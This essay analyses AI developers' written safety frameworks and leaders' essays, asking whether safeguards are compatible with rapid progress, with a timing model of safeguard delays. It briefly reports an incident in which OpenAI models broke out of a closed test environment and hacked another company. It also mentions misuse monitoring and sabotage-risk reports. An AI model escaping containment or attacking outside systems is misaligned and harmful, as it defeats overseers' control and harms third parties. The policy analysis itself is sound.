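# Do written safety frameworks make AI safety compatible with rapid progress? The developers' claim and its evidence

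## What a safety framework is and what it is said to show

Leaders of the companies that build the most capable AI systems often claim that a developer can adopt strong safeguards and deliver AI's benefits without slowing down. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, said in early 2025 that the company had a way to deploy even models with dangerous knowledge of biology "without compromising their commercial viability". He was speaking at the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*. Asked how Anthropic's mission shapes its conduct, he gave its written safety framework as one example and said the framework's commitments had so far held up pretty well.

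A written safety framework is a published policy in which a developer states which dangerous capabilities it tests its models for and what it will do when a model has them. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) on 19 September 2023, and OpenAI followed with its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) on 18 December 2023. Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024 and a third version in September 2025. Anthropic has revised its framework most often, and version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 8 July 2026, is the ninth. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), dated 15 April 2025, is only the second version. In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it was rewriting the document because its models were approaching or reaching the highest thresholds in it, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging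 Face* (2026). As of December, OpenAI appears not to have published the replacement, although its practice has changed since the announcement.

### From test to decision

A typical framework has four steps. The developer tests a model for a dangerous capability and compares the result with a capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability at which the framework calls for stronger protection. It then applies the safeguards that go with that threshold, and holds the model back if they are not ready. A safeguard here is any measure for reducing harm from a model, such as filters, limits on access, security against theft, or a halt to training.

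A model that fails a task once may succeed on the tenth attempt, or when a tester asks it to reason step by step. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, therefore lists "full capability elicitation" among the elements that developers' policies share, meaning that testers should try to draw out everything the model can do. In a review from October 2024, reproduced on its page of policy updates, Anthropic (2026) found that some of its evaluations had left out basic elicitation techniques. The first RSP had also mentioned a sixfold "scaling buffer", a margin to give warning before a larger model crossed the threshold, and Anthropic conceded that its methods could not predict such a margin with confidence. It judged the resulting risk minimal, which may be right for the models of 2024, but errors of elicitation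 always make a model look less capable than it is.

Thresholds are mostly descriptions, and somebody has to judge whether a model fits them. Anthropic based its scale, AI Safety Levels (ASLs), on biosafety levels, which rank laboratories by the danger of the germs they handle. Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations that a model calls for ASL-3 when an unskilled person could follow its instructions and do things with biological weapons that today take a doctorate in virology. OpenAI uses the labels High and Critical. Its *Path to Astra* (1 September 2026) placed a model at Critical for the first time, in cybersecurity. The company reported that, with the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step.

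Cases near a threshold are less clear. In February 2026 Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for automating AI research, but wrote in the same notice that ruling this out with confidence was "becoming increasingly difficult" and required more subjective assessments than it would like. It published a report on the model's sabotage risk anyway, so that it would not rely entirely on that judgement.

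Anthropic's October 2024 plan for ASL-3 models had four layers of safeguards against misuse: controls on who gets which kind of access, classifiers (small models that screen questions and answers in real time), slower monitoring that examines suspicious conversations afterwards, and a procedure for patching newly discovered ways around the filters. A separate list of safeguards covered theft of the model's weights, the numbers that training produces, because a thief who has them can run the model without the filters.

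A framework also sets a rule for when the company may proceed, which gives the other parts their force. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* as of May 2025, the company could deploy a model if its capabilities were far enough below the threshold, or if they had passed it and the stronger safeguards were in place, with a follow-up assessment to confirm that nothing further was necessary. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the first version had also committed Anthropic to pause development if it could not put adequate protections in place before the next level. The company rewrote the policy in February 2026 around published safety goals and risk reports. A clarification of April 2026 notes that Anthropic remains free to pause even where the policy does not require it, a freedom any company has with or without a framework.

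### One commitment followed through

Promises of this kind are called if-then commitments because they have the form "if a model can do X, we will not go on without safeguard Y". For example, a developer might promise that if a model can guide people without laboratory training through most of the steps of making a dangerous virus, the developer will not release it until its filters stop 99 of every 100 attempts to obtain the instructions.

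In March the developer finishes training a model. Its testers give one group of novices the model and another group only a search engine, then ask both groups to do harmless laboratory tasks that resemble the dangerous ones. The group with the model completes 60 percent of the steps, and the other group completes 15 percent. The developer had defined "most" as more than half, so the model has crossed the threshold.

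The release date then depends on the filters. If engineers built them over the winter and they stop 99.4 percent of the attempts that paid attackers make, the model goes out in April as planned. If they stop only 93 percent, the release waits until the engineers have improved them, say in June. The developer has kept its promise in both cases, but in the second, doing so delayed the release by two months.

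The invented promise is more specific than real ones because it includes a number. In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI presented the second version of its framework as setting stronger requirements for what it means to "sufficiently minimize" a risk. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical reading, credits the new text with a more sensible structure but objects that its sections on safeguards omit the level of assurance the safeguards must provide, so that it "isn't much of a commitment". This objection is serious because, without something like the 99 in 100, the developer decides what level is sufficient in June, when the release is already late.

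### Rules on release and rules on training

Between April and June, the invented company's staff kept using the finished model, including to write code for its successor, and the successor's training began on schedule. The promise allowed both because it restricted only release. A rule on release determines when outsiders get a model, and it can slow the growth of capability only indirectly, for example by postponing the sales that pay for the next training run. Rules on training and internal use can slow it directly. If the promise had also included the words "and we will not train a more capable model," the successor's training would have been delayed too.

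Internal use matters more as models do more of the work of building models. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* discusses a list of criticisms of Anthropic by the AI policy advocate Nathan Calvin, which includes the figure that Claude now "leads" 26 percent of the company's AI development tasks. A model doing that work contributes to capability progress even if customers can't buy it.

Under OpenAI's framework, a model that reaches a High threshold needs adequate safeguards before release, and one that reaches Critical also needs them during development. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which OpenAI published in September 2026, goes further. It proposes that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model earns rewards for succeeding at tasks.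 The fullest form of this documentation is a "safety case", an evidence-based argument about risk like those used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI calls that an "aspirational north star", so safety cases were still a goal at that point.

By November, OpenAI had described a working procedure. *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) divides a model's life into research in sealed environments, use by employees, and public release, with a safety review before each move to the next stage. It also says that frontier training should take place without live internet access. This rule governs how OpenAI trains its models, and it slows capability progress only to the extent that it makes training slower or less effective. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) covers unreleased models and describes a review before internal deployment.

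A second reason to care about the stages before release is that harm can happen during them. In July 2026 OpenAI models broke out of a closed test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, another AI company. California sued OpenAI on 16 November, and its attorney general called the attack "entirely foreseeable" (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*, 2026). No court has yet tested that allegation. A framework that governed only release would not have applied to the attack.

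According to People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control*, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, have proposed an if-then rule for all developers, not just a single company, under which they should demonstrate sufficient safeguards before advancing past each of a series of capability thresholds. Since that rule would govern how capable a model may become, it belongs with the rules on training.

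### Who can change a framework, and what the law requires

The developer wrote the promise and can rewrite it. The invented company, for example, could have changed 99 to 90 in May. Anthropic's October 2024 review describes a small real case. The company finished a round of evaluations three days after its three-month deadline, then lengthened the interval to six months, saying that a longer one would avoid rushed tests. That reason is sensible, but the company still relaxed a rule on its own authority after missing it.

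Both companies have set up their own bodies to provide internal checks. Since April 2026, Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has a role in the company's governance, has been able to request outside review of the risk reports, and it must approve the company's choice of reviewers. At OpenAI, a Safety Advisory Group can review decisions about risk, with oversight from a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

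The frameworks began as voluntary documents, and Anthropic (2026) still described the RSP as a "voluntary framework" when it announced the 2026 rewrite. OpenAI (2025) reported on its framework under the voluntary commitments that developers had made at government summits in Bletchley and Seoul. Lawmakers then built on the frameworks, which GovAI describes as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's AI Act. SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier AI Act, requires large developers to publish a framework. The RAISE Act imposes similar duties from 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026). Illinois passed a similar law, SB 315, in 2026, and a Code of Practice under the EU's AI Act calls for a comparable document.

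Most of this law is about disclosure. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei groups the three state laws together as transparency legislation, meant to make developers disclose their safety procedures and tests and report critical incidents. He now wants legislators to go further and give government the power to block a dangerous model's release.

The legal duty has also led developers to produce a second set of documents. OpenAI (2026) published its *Frontier Governance Framework* in May to show how its practices fit the Californian and European rules. The *Frontier Governance Framework* explains that the older Preparedness Framework may define catastrophic risk differently and does not depend on the law's thresholds of computing power. Anthropic also has a separate compliance framework, and Calvin complains that it contains no binding provisions on internal deployment. A leader who cites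 the company's framework as proof of its care could therefore mean either document, and the more ambitious promises tend to be in the voluntary one.

### Two meanings of progress

"Progress" in the leaders' claim can mean capability progress, which is how fast models become more able, or delivered benefit, which is how much good people get from using them. Safeguards can affect either without the other. In his talk, Amodei described a user who poses as a virology student to get dangerous instructions, and said that a model has to be smart enough not to be fooled. A filter that also blocks real virology students reduces delivered benefit without changing capability. Halting a training run slows capability progress by delaying the next model, while people keep using the current one.

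Capability progress also doesn't turn into benefits at a fixed rate. In the same policy essay, Amodei treats AI itself separately from fields that AI may speed up, such as medicine. A drug candidate typically takes seven to eight years to get through the regulatory pipeline, and he expects AI to overload that system unless regulators reform it. If he is right, delaying a model by a few months might make little difference to when patients receive a treatment, and faster models might not bring it much sooner. A company can therefore show that its safeguards left its products useful and its customers content without showing how fast capabilities are progressing. Evidence of rapid capability progress is likewise not enough to establish the benefits.

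By late 2026 the companies themselves were saying that safety takes time. OpenAI wrote in November that its new requirements "slow the pace of model releases". Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, still expected AI to bring great benefits at much reduced risk, but wanted the industry to slow down enough to manage that risk. This leaves open what evidence supports the claim that safeguards and rapid progress are compatible, and whether the claim holds only while the safeguards never change what a developer does or when.

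## What the leaders' essays and announcements say

Between February 2023 and November 2025, Altman, Amodei and their companies published eight texts that touch on how safety and progress fit together. Two are about a written safety framework, a third promises one, and the other five are about the future of AI more broadly.

### Safety research on capable models

Three months after the release of ChatGPT, Altman published OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023), which used AGI (artificial general intelligence) to mean AI systems "generally smarter than humans". He wrote that developers often have to make progress on safety and capabilities together, and that treating the two as separate is a "false dichotomy". His evidence was one sentence: "Our best safety work has come from working with our most capable models." He didn't say which work he meant, although elsewhere in the essay he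 cited the change from the first GPT-3 to InstructGPT and ChatGPT as an early example of making models easier to steer. One forum reader who found the passage sensible asked what the best safety work was.

The claim is plausible as a point about research, because nobody can test a method for supervising an AI that writes long programs on a model that can't write them. But this only supports studying the most capable model a company already has, which it could do for a year without training the next one. Altman added that the ratio of safety progress to capability progress has to increase. The ratio would double if safety progress became twice as fast or if capability progress became half as fast. He did not say which he expected.

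Altman also argued that OpenAI should release successively stronger models so that people and institutions could adapt gradually and mistakes would come to light while the stakes were low. On this view, releasing a model is itself a way to make AI safer, and frequent releases help the company learn. In *Sora update #1*, Altman (2025) applied the same reasoning to OpenAI's video app. Within days of the launch, he announced that rightsholders would get more control over the use of their characters, and he wrote that with a product out the company could "do more than just theorize". This approach works for cartoon characters because OpenAI can change the rules and remove the videos, but if a model had taught someone to make a pathogen, a later correction would not remove that knowledge.

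In 2023, Altman acknowledged that safety could slow development. He wrote that OpenAI would "significantly change our plans" if the balance between the upsides and downsides of deployment shifted, for example because releases empowered malicious actors or accelerated an unsafe race. He expected OpenAI's decisions to require more caution than many users would like. He also thought that the most advanced developers might at some point have to limit how fast their computing power grew, and that slowing down together "at critical junctures" would likely be important.

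In *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"*, published on his blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander compared the essay to a statement by an oil company that has no plans to stop its normal business but intends to do an amazing job on climate change at some indefinite point in the future. He worried that commercial interest would incline even an honest company to wait for a final proof of danger that never arrives. A written framework partly addresses this worry, because the developer specifies in advance which test result counts as one of those junctures. OpenAI had no such framework when the essay appeared. Altman called for public standards on when a developer should stop a training run, and OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework followed ten months after the essay.

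Anthropic's *Core Views on AI Safety* (March 2023) covers similar ground and is more open about the conflict. The company argued that safety research needs frontier models because large models differ in kind from small ones, and it said this created a "difficult trade-off". Safety research might speed up the deployment of dangerous technology, but too much caution would leave the most careful researchers studying systems far behind the frontier. Anthropic wrote that it might prefer a transition that took centuries, but that it had to prepare for the outcomes it expected.

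That document describes three scenarios, according to how hard it turns out to be to make advanced AI safe. If it is easy, Anthropic expected its alignment work (getting AI systems to pursue what people intend) to speed up the arrival of beneficial uses. In the intermediate scenario, its main contribution would be to find and spread safe ways of training powerful systems. If the problem is close to insoluble, the company's job would be to prove this and help halt AI progress. It warned that signs of this last scenario "may be sudden and hard to spot". For Anthropic in 2023, then, whether safety and rapid progress are compatible depended on how hard the safety problem is, which nobody knew.

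For the easy case, Anthropic could point to reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains models on people's ratings of their answers. It defended this as real safety research although it "also generates economic value". The example is a good one because the method made models both better behaved and easier to sell, but it concerns a problem that developers had already found manageable. *Core Views* also promises a framework. Anthropic planned to commit publicly to developing models beyond a certain capability threshold only if it could meet safety standards, and to let an outside organisation evaluate its models.

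### The framework as a way to keep scaling

The RSP followed in September 2023, and Anthropic's announcement tied safety to progress more directly than any of the essays. The company argued that its commitment to pause gave it a reason to solve the safety problems, because solving them would allow it to keep scaling. If other developers adopted similar policies, they would all have the same incentive, an idea Anthropic calls a race to the top.

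This argument is about incentives, and it can be correct even if the safety problems take a long time to solve. A student who must pass an exam to enter the second year has a strong reason to study, but may still lose a year. The policy was new and had no track record, so Anthropic's announcement instead offered a comparison with the testing that car and aircraft makers do before a product goes on sale.

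Anthropic also assured customers that the policy would not change current uses of Claude or interrupt access to its products. It could easily promise this because it classified its models at the time as ASL-2, a level whose requirements largely matched what the company was already doing.

Amodei presented the policy to governments at the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park that November. He argued that developers can predict general improvement in models, but not when a model will acquire a particular skill, including a dangerous one. He compared this to a car industry in which any new model might turn out to have a dangerous new power. He concluded that developers need frequent tests and if-then commitments. He described the RSP as a prototype for regulation and did not want governments to treat it as a substitute.

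The remarks make a case for having a framework, but they contain no estimate of how much following one would slow development. There is some reason to expect delays, because if nobody knows when a dangerous skill will appear, nobody can be sure that the safeguards for it will be ready in time.

### Solving "the remaining problems"

By September 2024 both companies had frameworks in force, and Altman wrote about the future in a very different tone. *The Intelligence Age*, a post on his personal website, contains the line "Deep learning works, and we will solve the remaining problems", which Axios' *Altman's hazy AI utopia* (2024) quotes as his verdict on AI. Deep learning means training large neural networks on data, and Altman's evidence was that it had kept improving as developers put more resources into it. That is good evidence about capability, but it has no obvious bearing on whether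 people can control what they build, and still less on how long it will take them to learn.

Heise online's *OpenAI boss predicts "age of intelligence"* reports that Altman's post mentions upheaval in the labour market and warns that if computing power stays scarce, AI could become a tool for the rich and a cause of wars. The remedy for scarcity is to build more chips and power plants, so this risk is a reason to go faster. The article adds that critics complained he left out the existential risks that people fear from AI.

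Altman's closing passage comes closest to linking safety with benefit. He wrote that the story would not be entirely positive, but that "the upside is so tremendous" that people owe it to themselves and to the future to work out how to get past the risks. SiliconANGLE (2024), which quotes the passage, also reports that the AI critic Gary Marcus published a marked-up version of the post and dismissed it as a sales pitch. Whatever Altman's motive, a large upside is a reason to want the risks solved, but it would be just as large if solving them took twenty years. The Preparedness Framework, then nine months old, does not appear in these reports or in the longer extracts in McKay's *Conviction and the Path to The Intelligence Age*.

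### What *Machines of Loving Grace* takes for granted

Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), published a month later, is far longer and more specific. Amodei asks what would happen after "powerful AI" arrives. He defines this as a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, able to work alone for days or weeks, and running as millions of copies at 10 to 100 times human speed. His central prediction is that such AI could compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into 5 to 10 years, which might eliminate most cancer and double the human lifespan. He also discusses economic growth in poor countries, democracy and the future of work, but with less confidence.

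Near the top of his essay, Amodei writes that one of his main reasons for focusing on risks is that they are "the only thing standing between us" and a fundamentally positive future. This implies that the good future will follow if people deal with the risks. That is a strong reason to work on them, but it doesn't show how long the work will take.

He also writes that the basic development of AI and many of its benefits seem inevitable because powerful market forces drive them. He says this to explain why he and Anthropic talk more about risks than benefits. He thinks effort on the risks achieves more, because people can greatly change how likely the risks are, while the benefits will mostly arrive anyway. He does not claim here that safe development is as fast as unsafe development. If market forces carry AI forward regardless, one careful company won't stop the industry, but it may still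 fall behind.

Amodei adds an exception in brackets: "unless the risks derail everything". One could argue from this that safeguards protect progress, because a catastrophe would stop it altogether, but he doesn't develop that argument in the essay.

#### A clock that starts late

The 5 to 10 years in the prediction begin when powerful AI exists. Amodei explicitly sets aside how and when that will happen, saying only that it could be as early as 2026 or take much longer. This limits the essay's use as evidence about pace. His forecast for the decade after powerful AI arrives would be the same whether developers built it with adequate safeguards in 2027 or stopped for six years to work on alignment and finished in 2033.

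Amodei also sets aside the dangers that arise after the forecast begins, describing the essay's subject as a world in which "everything goes right". He lists five things that would limit how fast even a very intelligent system could get results: the speed of the physical world, missing data, the inherent complexity of some problems, constraints from human society, and the laws of physics. Making the AI safe isn't on the list. Under human constraints, he notes that an aligned AI would not want to break laws or harm people, and that with an unaligned one "we're back to talking about risks". He allows no time for solving the safety problem because he assumes it has been solved before the forecast begins.

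Clinical trials are the only safety procedure whose delay Amodei estimates. He thinks they involve unnecessary bureaucracy, and that regulators, who took nine months to approve the mRNA vaccines for COVID, should arguably have needed about two. But he attributes much of the slowness to the drugs themselves, because it takes a large study to measure a small benefit against serious side effects, and drugs that work very well get through faster. He allows about a year from start to finish for such a drug, assumes that companies test many at once, and concludes that delays of this size are "very compatible with radical transformation in 5-10 years".

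To argue that AI safeguards are compatible with progress, one would have to name the procedure, estimate the delay, and compare it with the period in question. Amodei does this for medicines but not for AI. He also doesn't suggest that AI safety will come easily. He closes by writing that the good outcome will take "a huge amount of effort and struggle" and that AI companies must do their part in preventing risks.

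#### The low-tax objection

In a forum discussion of the essay, one reader wrote that Amodei had left misalignment out on purpose. In this reader's interpretation, Amodei assumes that developers have aligned their AI by a method with such a low "tax" that practically everyone adopts it. An alignment tax is the performance, money or time a developer loses by making a model safe.

Amodei's own remark about market forces explains why the tax would have to be low. If a safe model cost twice as much to run as an unsafe one of equal ability, some developers would sell the unsafe one, and the kind of system he has set aside would become widespread. Everything can go right without enforcement only if competitors gain very little by skipping safety.

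The objection is right that Amodei presupposes a solution, but it goes too far if it means that the solution must impose only a small burden. Governments could compel every developer to use a burdensome method. A developer with a long lead could adopt one voluntarily and stay ahead, and Amodei does want a coalition of democracies to gain a clear advantage in powerful AI, although his reasons are military and political. A safeguard that halved the speed of an AI working at 10 to 100 times human speed would still leave it working at 5 to 50 times, and in biology he expects experiments to be a bottleneck in any case. The essay is consistent with a small burden, with a large burden imposed on every developer, and with a long delay beforehand, so it isn't evidence for any of them.

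Defenders on the forum replied that Amodei says in the second paragraph that he will sketch what the upside might look like, and that this is a coherent thing to do. This seems correct as a defence of the essay. But in making it, they concede that Amodei was describing a possible good outcome, so the essay can't be cited as proof that safety and speed go together.

Another reader accepted that the purpose was clear but objected that Amodei had written a long, accessible account of the benefits while Anthropic had published nothing of similar reach about human extinction. Others pointed to his written testimony to the US Congress in July 2023, which mentions existential risk as a serious possibility, and to his signature on a public statement about that risk. He later wrote a companion essay on the dangers, which Mowshowitz's *On The Adolescence of Technology* reviews.

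Even in his most optimistic essay, Amodei does not treat faster progress as always better. Some readers criticized the essay because they thought AI would go far beyond the best human experts within the 5 to 10 years it covers, and one wrote that if Amodei expected people to hold progress back deliberately, he should say so. He comes close to saying this in a footnote, where he defends his predictions against the charge that they are tame. He thinks people can only handle so much change at once, and that the pace he describes is probably near the limit of what society can absorb without extreme turbulence.

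### Alignment first, then distribution

In *The Gentle Singularity*, a June 2025 post, Altman put safety before distribution. He wrote that "we do need to solve the safety issues, technically and societally", and that it is then critically important to give people wide access to superintelligence, meaning AI well beyond human ability. He suggested that the best path "might be something like" solving the alignment problem first, then focusing on making superintelligence cheap and widely available. By solving alignment, he meant that developers can robustly guarantee that AI systems act on what people collectively want over the long term. His example of misalignment is the social media feed, which keeps people scrolling at the expense of what they would prefer on reflection.

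Taken literally, the order means that wide access has to wait for alignment, however long that takes. Altman doesn't estimate the wait or give evidence that it will be short. He writes that technological progress will keep accelerating and that most of the path ahead is now lit, but he supports this with what AI can already do and how people adapted to earlier changes in their work. The post ends with a wish that humanity may "scale smoothly, exponentially and uneventfully through superintelligence". It doesn't mention the Preparedness Framework, whose second version OpenAI had published two months before.

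In September 2025 Altman wrote in a short post, *Abundant Intelligence*, that OpenAI wanted to create a factory that could produce a gigawatt of new AI infrastructure every week, for running models and training better ones. He argued that with too little computing power, society might have to choose between curing cancer and tutoring every student on earth. Nobody wants to make that choice, he wrote, so "let's go build". The post doesn't mention alignment. The two posts are consistent, because a company can build data centres while its researchers work on safety. But once a company has paid for data centres, it loses more money for every month it can't use them fully, so building first makes a long wait for alignment more expensive.

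OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations* (November 2025) goes furthest in joining safety and progress, because it defines safety as "the practice of enabling AI's positive impacts by mitigating the negative ones". Defined this way, safety can't conflict with the positive impacts. Somebody still has to decide whether a particular safeguard is worth having, though, because a filter that also blocks real virology students prevents some of those impacts.

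OpenAI argues from history, pointing out that building codes and fire standards have saved countless lives and that cybersecurity reduced the risks of the internet to a level society could live with. Both examples are reasonable evidence that an industry can grow under safety rules, and they show that the rules were worth having. They don't show how much the rules slowed construction or software, or whether the same kind of rule would do more harm to a technology that changes every few months.

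OpenAI also treats AI differently depending on how capable it is. It wants AI at around the level of 2025 to spread everywhere with minimal additional regulation, but says nobody should deploy superintelligent systems without being able to "robustly align and control them". It raises the question of "whether the whole field should slow development" as AI approaches the ability to improve itself, and hopes safety research will help answer it. The document recommends that leading developers agree on shared safety principles, but doesn't name the framework OpenAI already had.

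### What commentators have added

Readers supply some of the confidence they find in these texts. Longterm Wiki's catalogue entry for *Machines of Loving Grace* describes Amodei's essay as a key statement of a "responsible scaling" philosophy that pairs aggressive safety work with a positive vision. Anthropic has a responsible scaling policy and the essay has a positive vision, but Amodei mentions no framework in it and doesn't argue that the policy delivers the vision. McKay, an enthusiast for Altman's *The Intelligence Age*, urges society to commit as many resources as it can to Altman's future while striving to minimise harm, a pairing that is McKay's own interpretation of the post. *Comments on OpenAI's "Planning for AGI and beyond"* is a set of notes by someone who had reviewed Altman's draft. A reader's comment on it takes the 2023 promise to change plans to mean that OpenAI was ready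 to stop its continuous deployment, though Altman had not specified a stop.

Readers have also made the opposite mistake. Ars Technica's *What the heck is wrong with our AI overlords?* (2026) summarises the thesis of *The Gentle Singularity* as AI being "all upside", although Altman writes in the post that whole classes of jobs will go away and that a small misalignment could do great harm across hundreds of millions of users. *Sam Altman's 'gentle singularity' message to an anxious public*, from Faster, Please!, a newsletter that favours rapid growth, more accurately treats the post as a serious attempt to inform and persuade by a man with an interest in the outcome.

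| Text | Claim about safety and progress | Evidence offered | Written framework mentioned? |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023) | The two often have to advance together | OpenAI's best safety work used its most capable models | No; OpenAI had none yet |
| *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023) | It depends on how hard alignment is | Training on human feedback was useful for safety and for sales | Promised |
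| RSP announcement (2023) | Solving safety problems allows further scaling | Incentives; comparison with cars and aircraft | Yes, it is the subject |
| Amodei's summit remarks (2023) | Frequent tests and planned responses can handle unpredictable dangers | Dangerous skills appear without warning | Yes, it is the subject |
| *The Intelligence Age* (2024) | "We will solve the remaining problems" | Deep learning improves with scale | None in the press accounts |
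| *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) | Only the risks stand in the way of a good future | None on the cost of safety; the essay starts from aligned AI | No |
| *The Gentle Singularity* (2025) | Solve alignment, then distribute widely | None on how long alignment takes | No |
| *AI progress and recommendations* (2025) | Safety enables AI's positive impacts | Building codes, fire standards, cybersecurity | No |

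## When a safeguard binds, and four meanings of "compatible"

None of the eight texts contains an estimate of how long safeguards take to build compared with the AI models they are for. That comparison determines whether a safeguard delays anything. A safeguard binds if it changes what the developer does or when, and is otherwise slack. A speed limit of 120 kilometres an hour binds a driver who would like to do 150, but is slack for one stuck behind a lorry at 80.

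### A timing model

Some arithmetic makes this more exact. It is an illustration with invented numbers, for one AI model, one set of safeguards and a developer that keeps its promise. Let C be the month in which the AI model is ready for release, and S the month in which its safeguards are ready. The developer has to wait for whichever comes later, so

release = max(C, S)

delay = max(0, S − C)

where max means the larger of the two values. When the safeguards are ready first, S − C is negative and the delay is zero.

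Suppose an AI model will be ready in month 10, and engineers start on the safeguards in month 6. If the work takes three months, they finish in month 9 with a month to spare. If it takes seven, they finish in month 13 and the release is three months late. Now suppose researchers find a faster way to train, and the model is ready in month 7. The three-month job still ends in month 9, but it now delays the release by two months, even though the framework and the engineers' pace haven't changed.

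| Case | AI model ready (C) | Safeguard work starts | Work takes | Safeguards ready (S) | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short safeguard work | 10 | 6 | 3 | 9 | 0 |
| Long safeguard work | 10 | 6 | 7 | 13 | 3 |
| Short work, faster training | 7 | 6 | 3 | 9 | 2 |
| Short work, faster training, earlier start | 7 | 4 | 3 | 7 | 0 |
| Long work, everything after month 6 twice as fast | 8 | 6 | 3.5 | 9.5 | 1.5 |

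Compatibility in this sense depends on whether engineers can build the required safeguards before the next AI model needs them. A framework can specify what the safeguards must achieve, but not how long they will take to build or how soon they will be needed.

The obvious remedy is to start earlier. Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea of if-then commitments, recommends this in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024), a primer for the Carnegie Endowment. He argues that a developer should forecast when its models will reach a dangerous capability and staff its safety teams to be ready by then. He quotes Anthropic's statement that several of its teams had to "greatly ramp up hiring" to have a reasonable chance of meeting the ASL-3 standard in time. But hiring speeds up engineering more reliably than research. Karnofsky points out that nobody knew how to make models refuse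 harmful requests reliably without making them refuse nearly everything, and that a solution wasn't guaranteed by any particular date. In a later article, *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency* (2024), he suggests that early release and iteration may be the best hope of reducing risk fast enough.

Some of the work can't start until the AI model is finished. If testers need two months with that model to look for ways around its filters, S can't come before C + 2. This is a problem for Altman's argument that the best safety work uses the most capable models. The more a safeguard depends on studying the new model, the less of it can be ready when the model is. Practice on the previous model shortens the wait only to the extent that the two models behave alike.

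AI may also speed up the safety work. In the last row of the table, everyone works twice as fast from month 6, and the delay falls from three months to one and a half. The safeguards are still late because the same speedup makes the AI model ready earlier.

Uncertainty about when safeguards will be ready adds delay even if their average finish date matches the model's. Suppose the AI model will certainly be ready in month 10, while the safeguards are equally likely to be ready in month 7 or month 13. The average for the safeguards is also month 10, but half the time they delay the release by three months, so the average delay is one and a half months. Finishing the safeguards early doesn't offset this, because the company can't release a model it hasn't finished.

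The formula also misses one kind of delay. Suppose the company could have finished its AI model in month 8, but it moved some engineers to the filters, so the filters are ready in month 9 and the model in month 10. S − C is negative and the model never waits for the filters, yet the release comes two months later than it would have without the safeguard. By the definition above, the safeguard has bound. A developer that counts only the days a finished model spent waiting will therefore underestimate how much its safeguards delay releases.

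### Four readings of the claim

A leader who says that safeguards and rapid progress are compatible could mean at least four things, and different evidence would refute each.

On the no-delay reading, safeguards are always ready in time, so they never hold anything up. No other reading assumes this, and one release or training run that had to wait for a safeguard is enough to refute it as a general claim. METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023), published when the organisation was still called ARC Evals, comes close to this as an aim. It includes a graph of protective measures staying ahead of dangerous capabilities, which is what METR wanted to happen. But it also describes what should happen if the measures fall behind, and the developers' own documents provide for that case too, which in the timing model is the case where S is later than C. In *Responsible Capability Scaling*,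 Anthropic promised to pause scaling or delay deployment "whenever our scaling capability outstrips our ability to comply" with its safety procedures. A promise to wait for safeguards does not imply that they will always be ready in time. Google DeepMind's first framework, which Karnofsky quotes, likewise allowed for a model that reaches a threshold before the mitigations are ready.

A record of releases without delay supports this reading less than it seems to. A developer might have 12 months to prepare safeguards for one generation of AI model, 8 for the next and 5 for the one after, while the work takes 3 months, then 5, then 7, because more dangerous models need stronger protection. After the second release, the developer could truthfully say that its safeguards had never delayed anything, though its slack had shrunk from 9 months to 3. The third release would be 2 months late.

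On the low-cost reading, safeguards do slow progress, but too little to matter. They may bind any number of times, provided the loss is minor each time. To make this testable, the speaker has to state in advance how large a loss would be too much, and in what unit. Otherwise the speaker can call any delay small afterwards. The unit matters because three months is only 5 percent of a five-year programme, but a long time for a company whose rivals release a new model every two months.

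The permission reading instead compares release with safeguards to no release at all, so in the seven-month case the public gets the AI model in month 13 rather than never. METR gave the clearest early example when it observed that the ability to help develop bioweapons would probably arrive together with very beneficial abilities, such as help with medical research. A developer that could prevent the harmful use and protect the model from theft could go on offering the rest. This reading is false if the developer would have released the model anyway, or if the safeguards don't work well enough to make the release acceptable. It therefore requires a rule that binds strongly enough to keep an unprotected model off the market.

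On the net-gain reading, safeguards delay work now but save more time later by building trust and avoiding accidents. Suppose skipping them would save three months but carry a 20 percent chance of an accident that shuts the company down for 18 months. The expected loss from skipping them is 3.6 months, so the safeguards save time overall. If the chance were 10 percent, the expected loss would be 1.8 months, and the safeguards would cause more delay than they prevent. The reading is false whenever the delay exceeds the later savings, but this is hard to check because nobody can observe an accident that didn't happen, and someone has to estimate how likely it was.

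#### Moving from one reading to another

A speaker can switch between meanings of "compatible" without anyone noticing, because the word stays the same. Suppose an executive says that safeguards don't slow the company down, and an interviewer mentions a release that came three months late. The executive answers that without the safeguards the company couldn't have released the model at all. When the interviewer asks whether the company would really have withheld it, the executive says that customers buy from companies they trust. All three statements may be true, and the last two may be good reasons to have safeguards, but neither shows that safeguards don't slow the company down.

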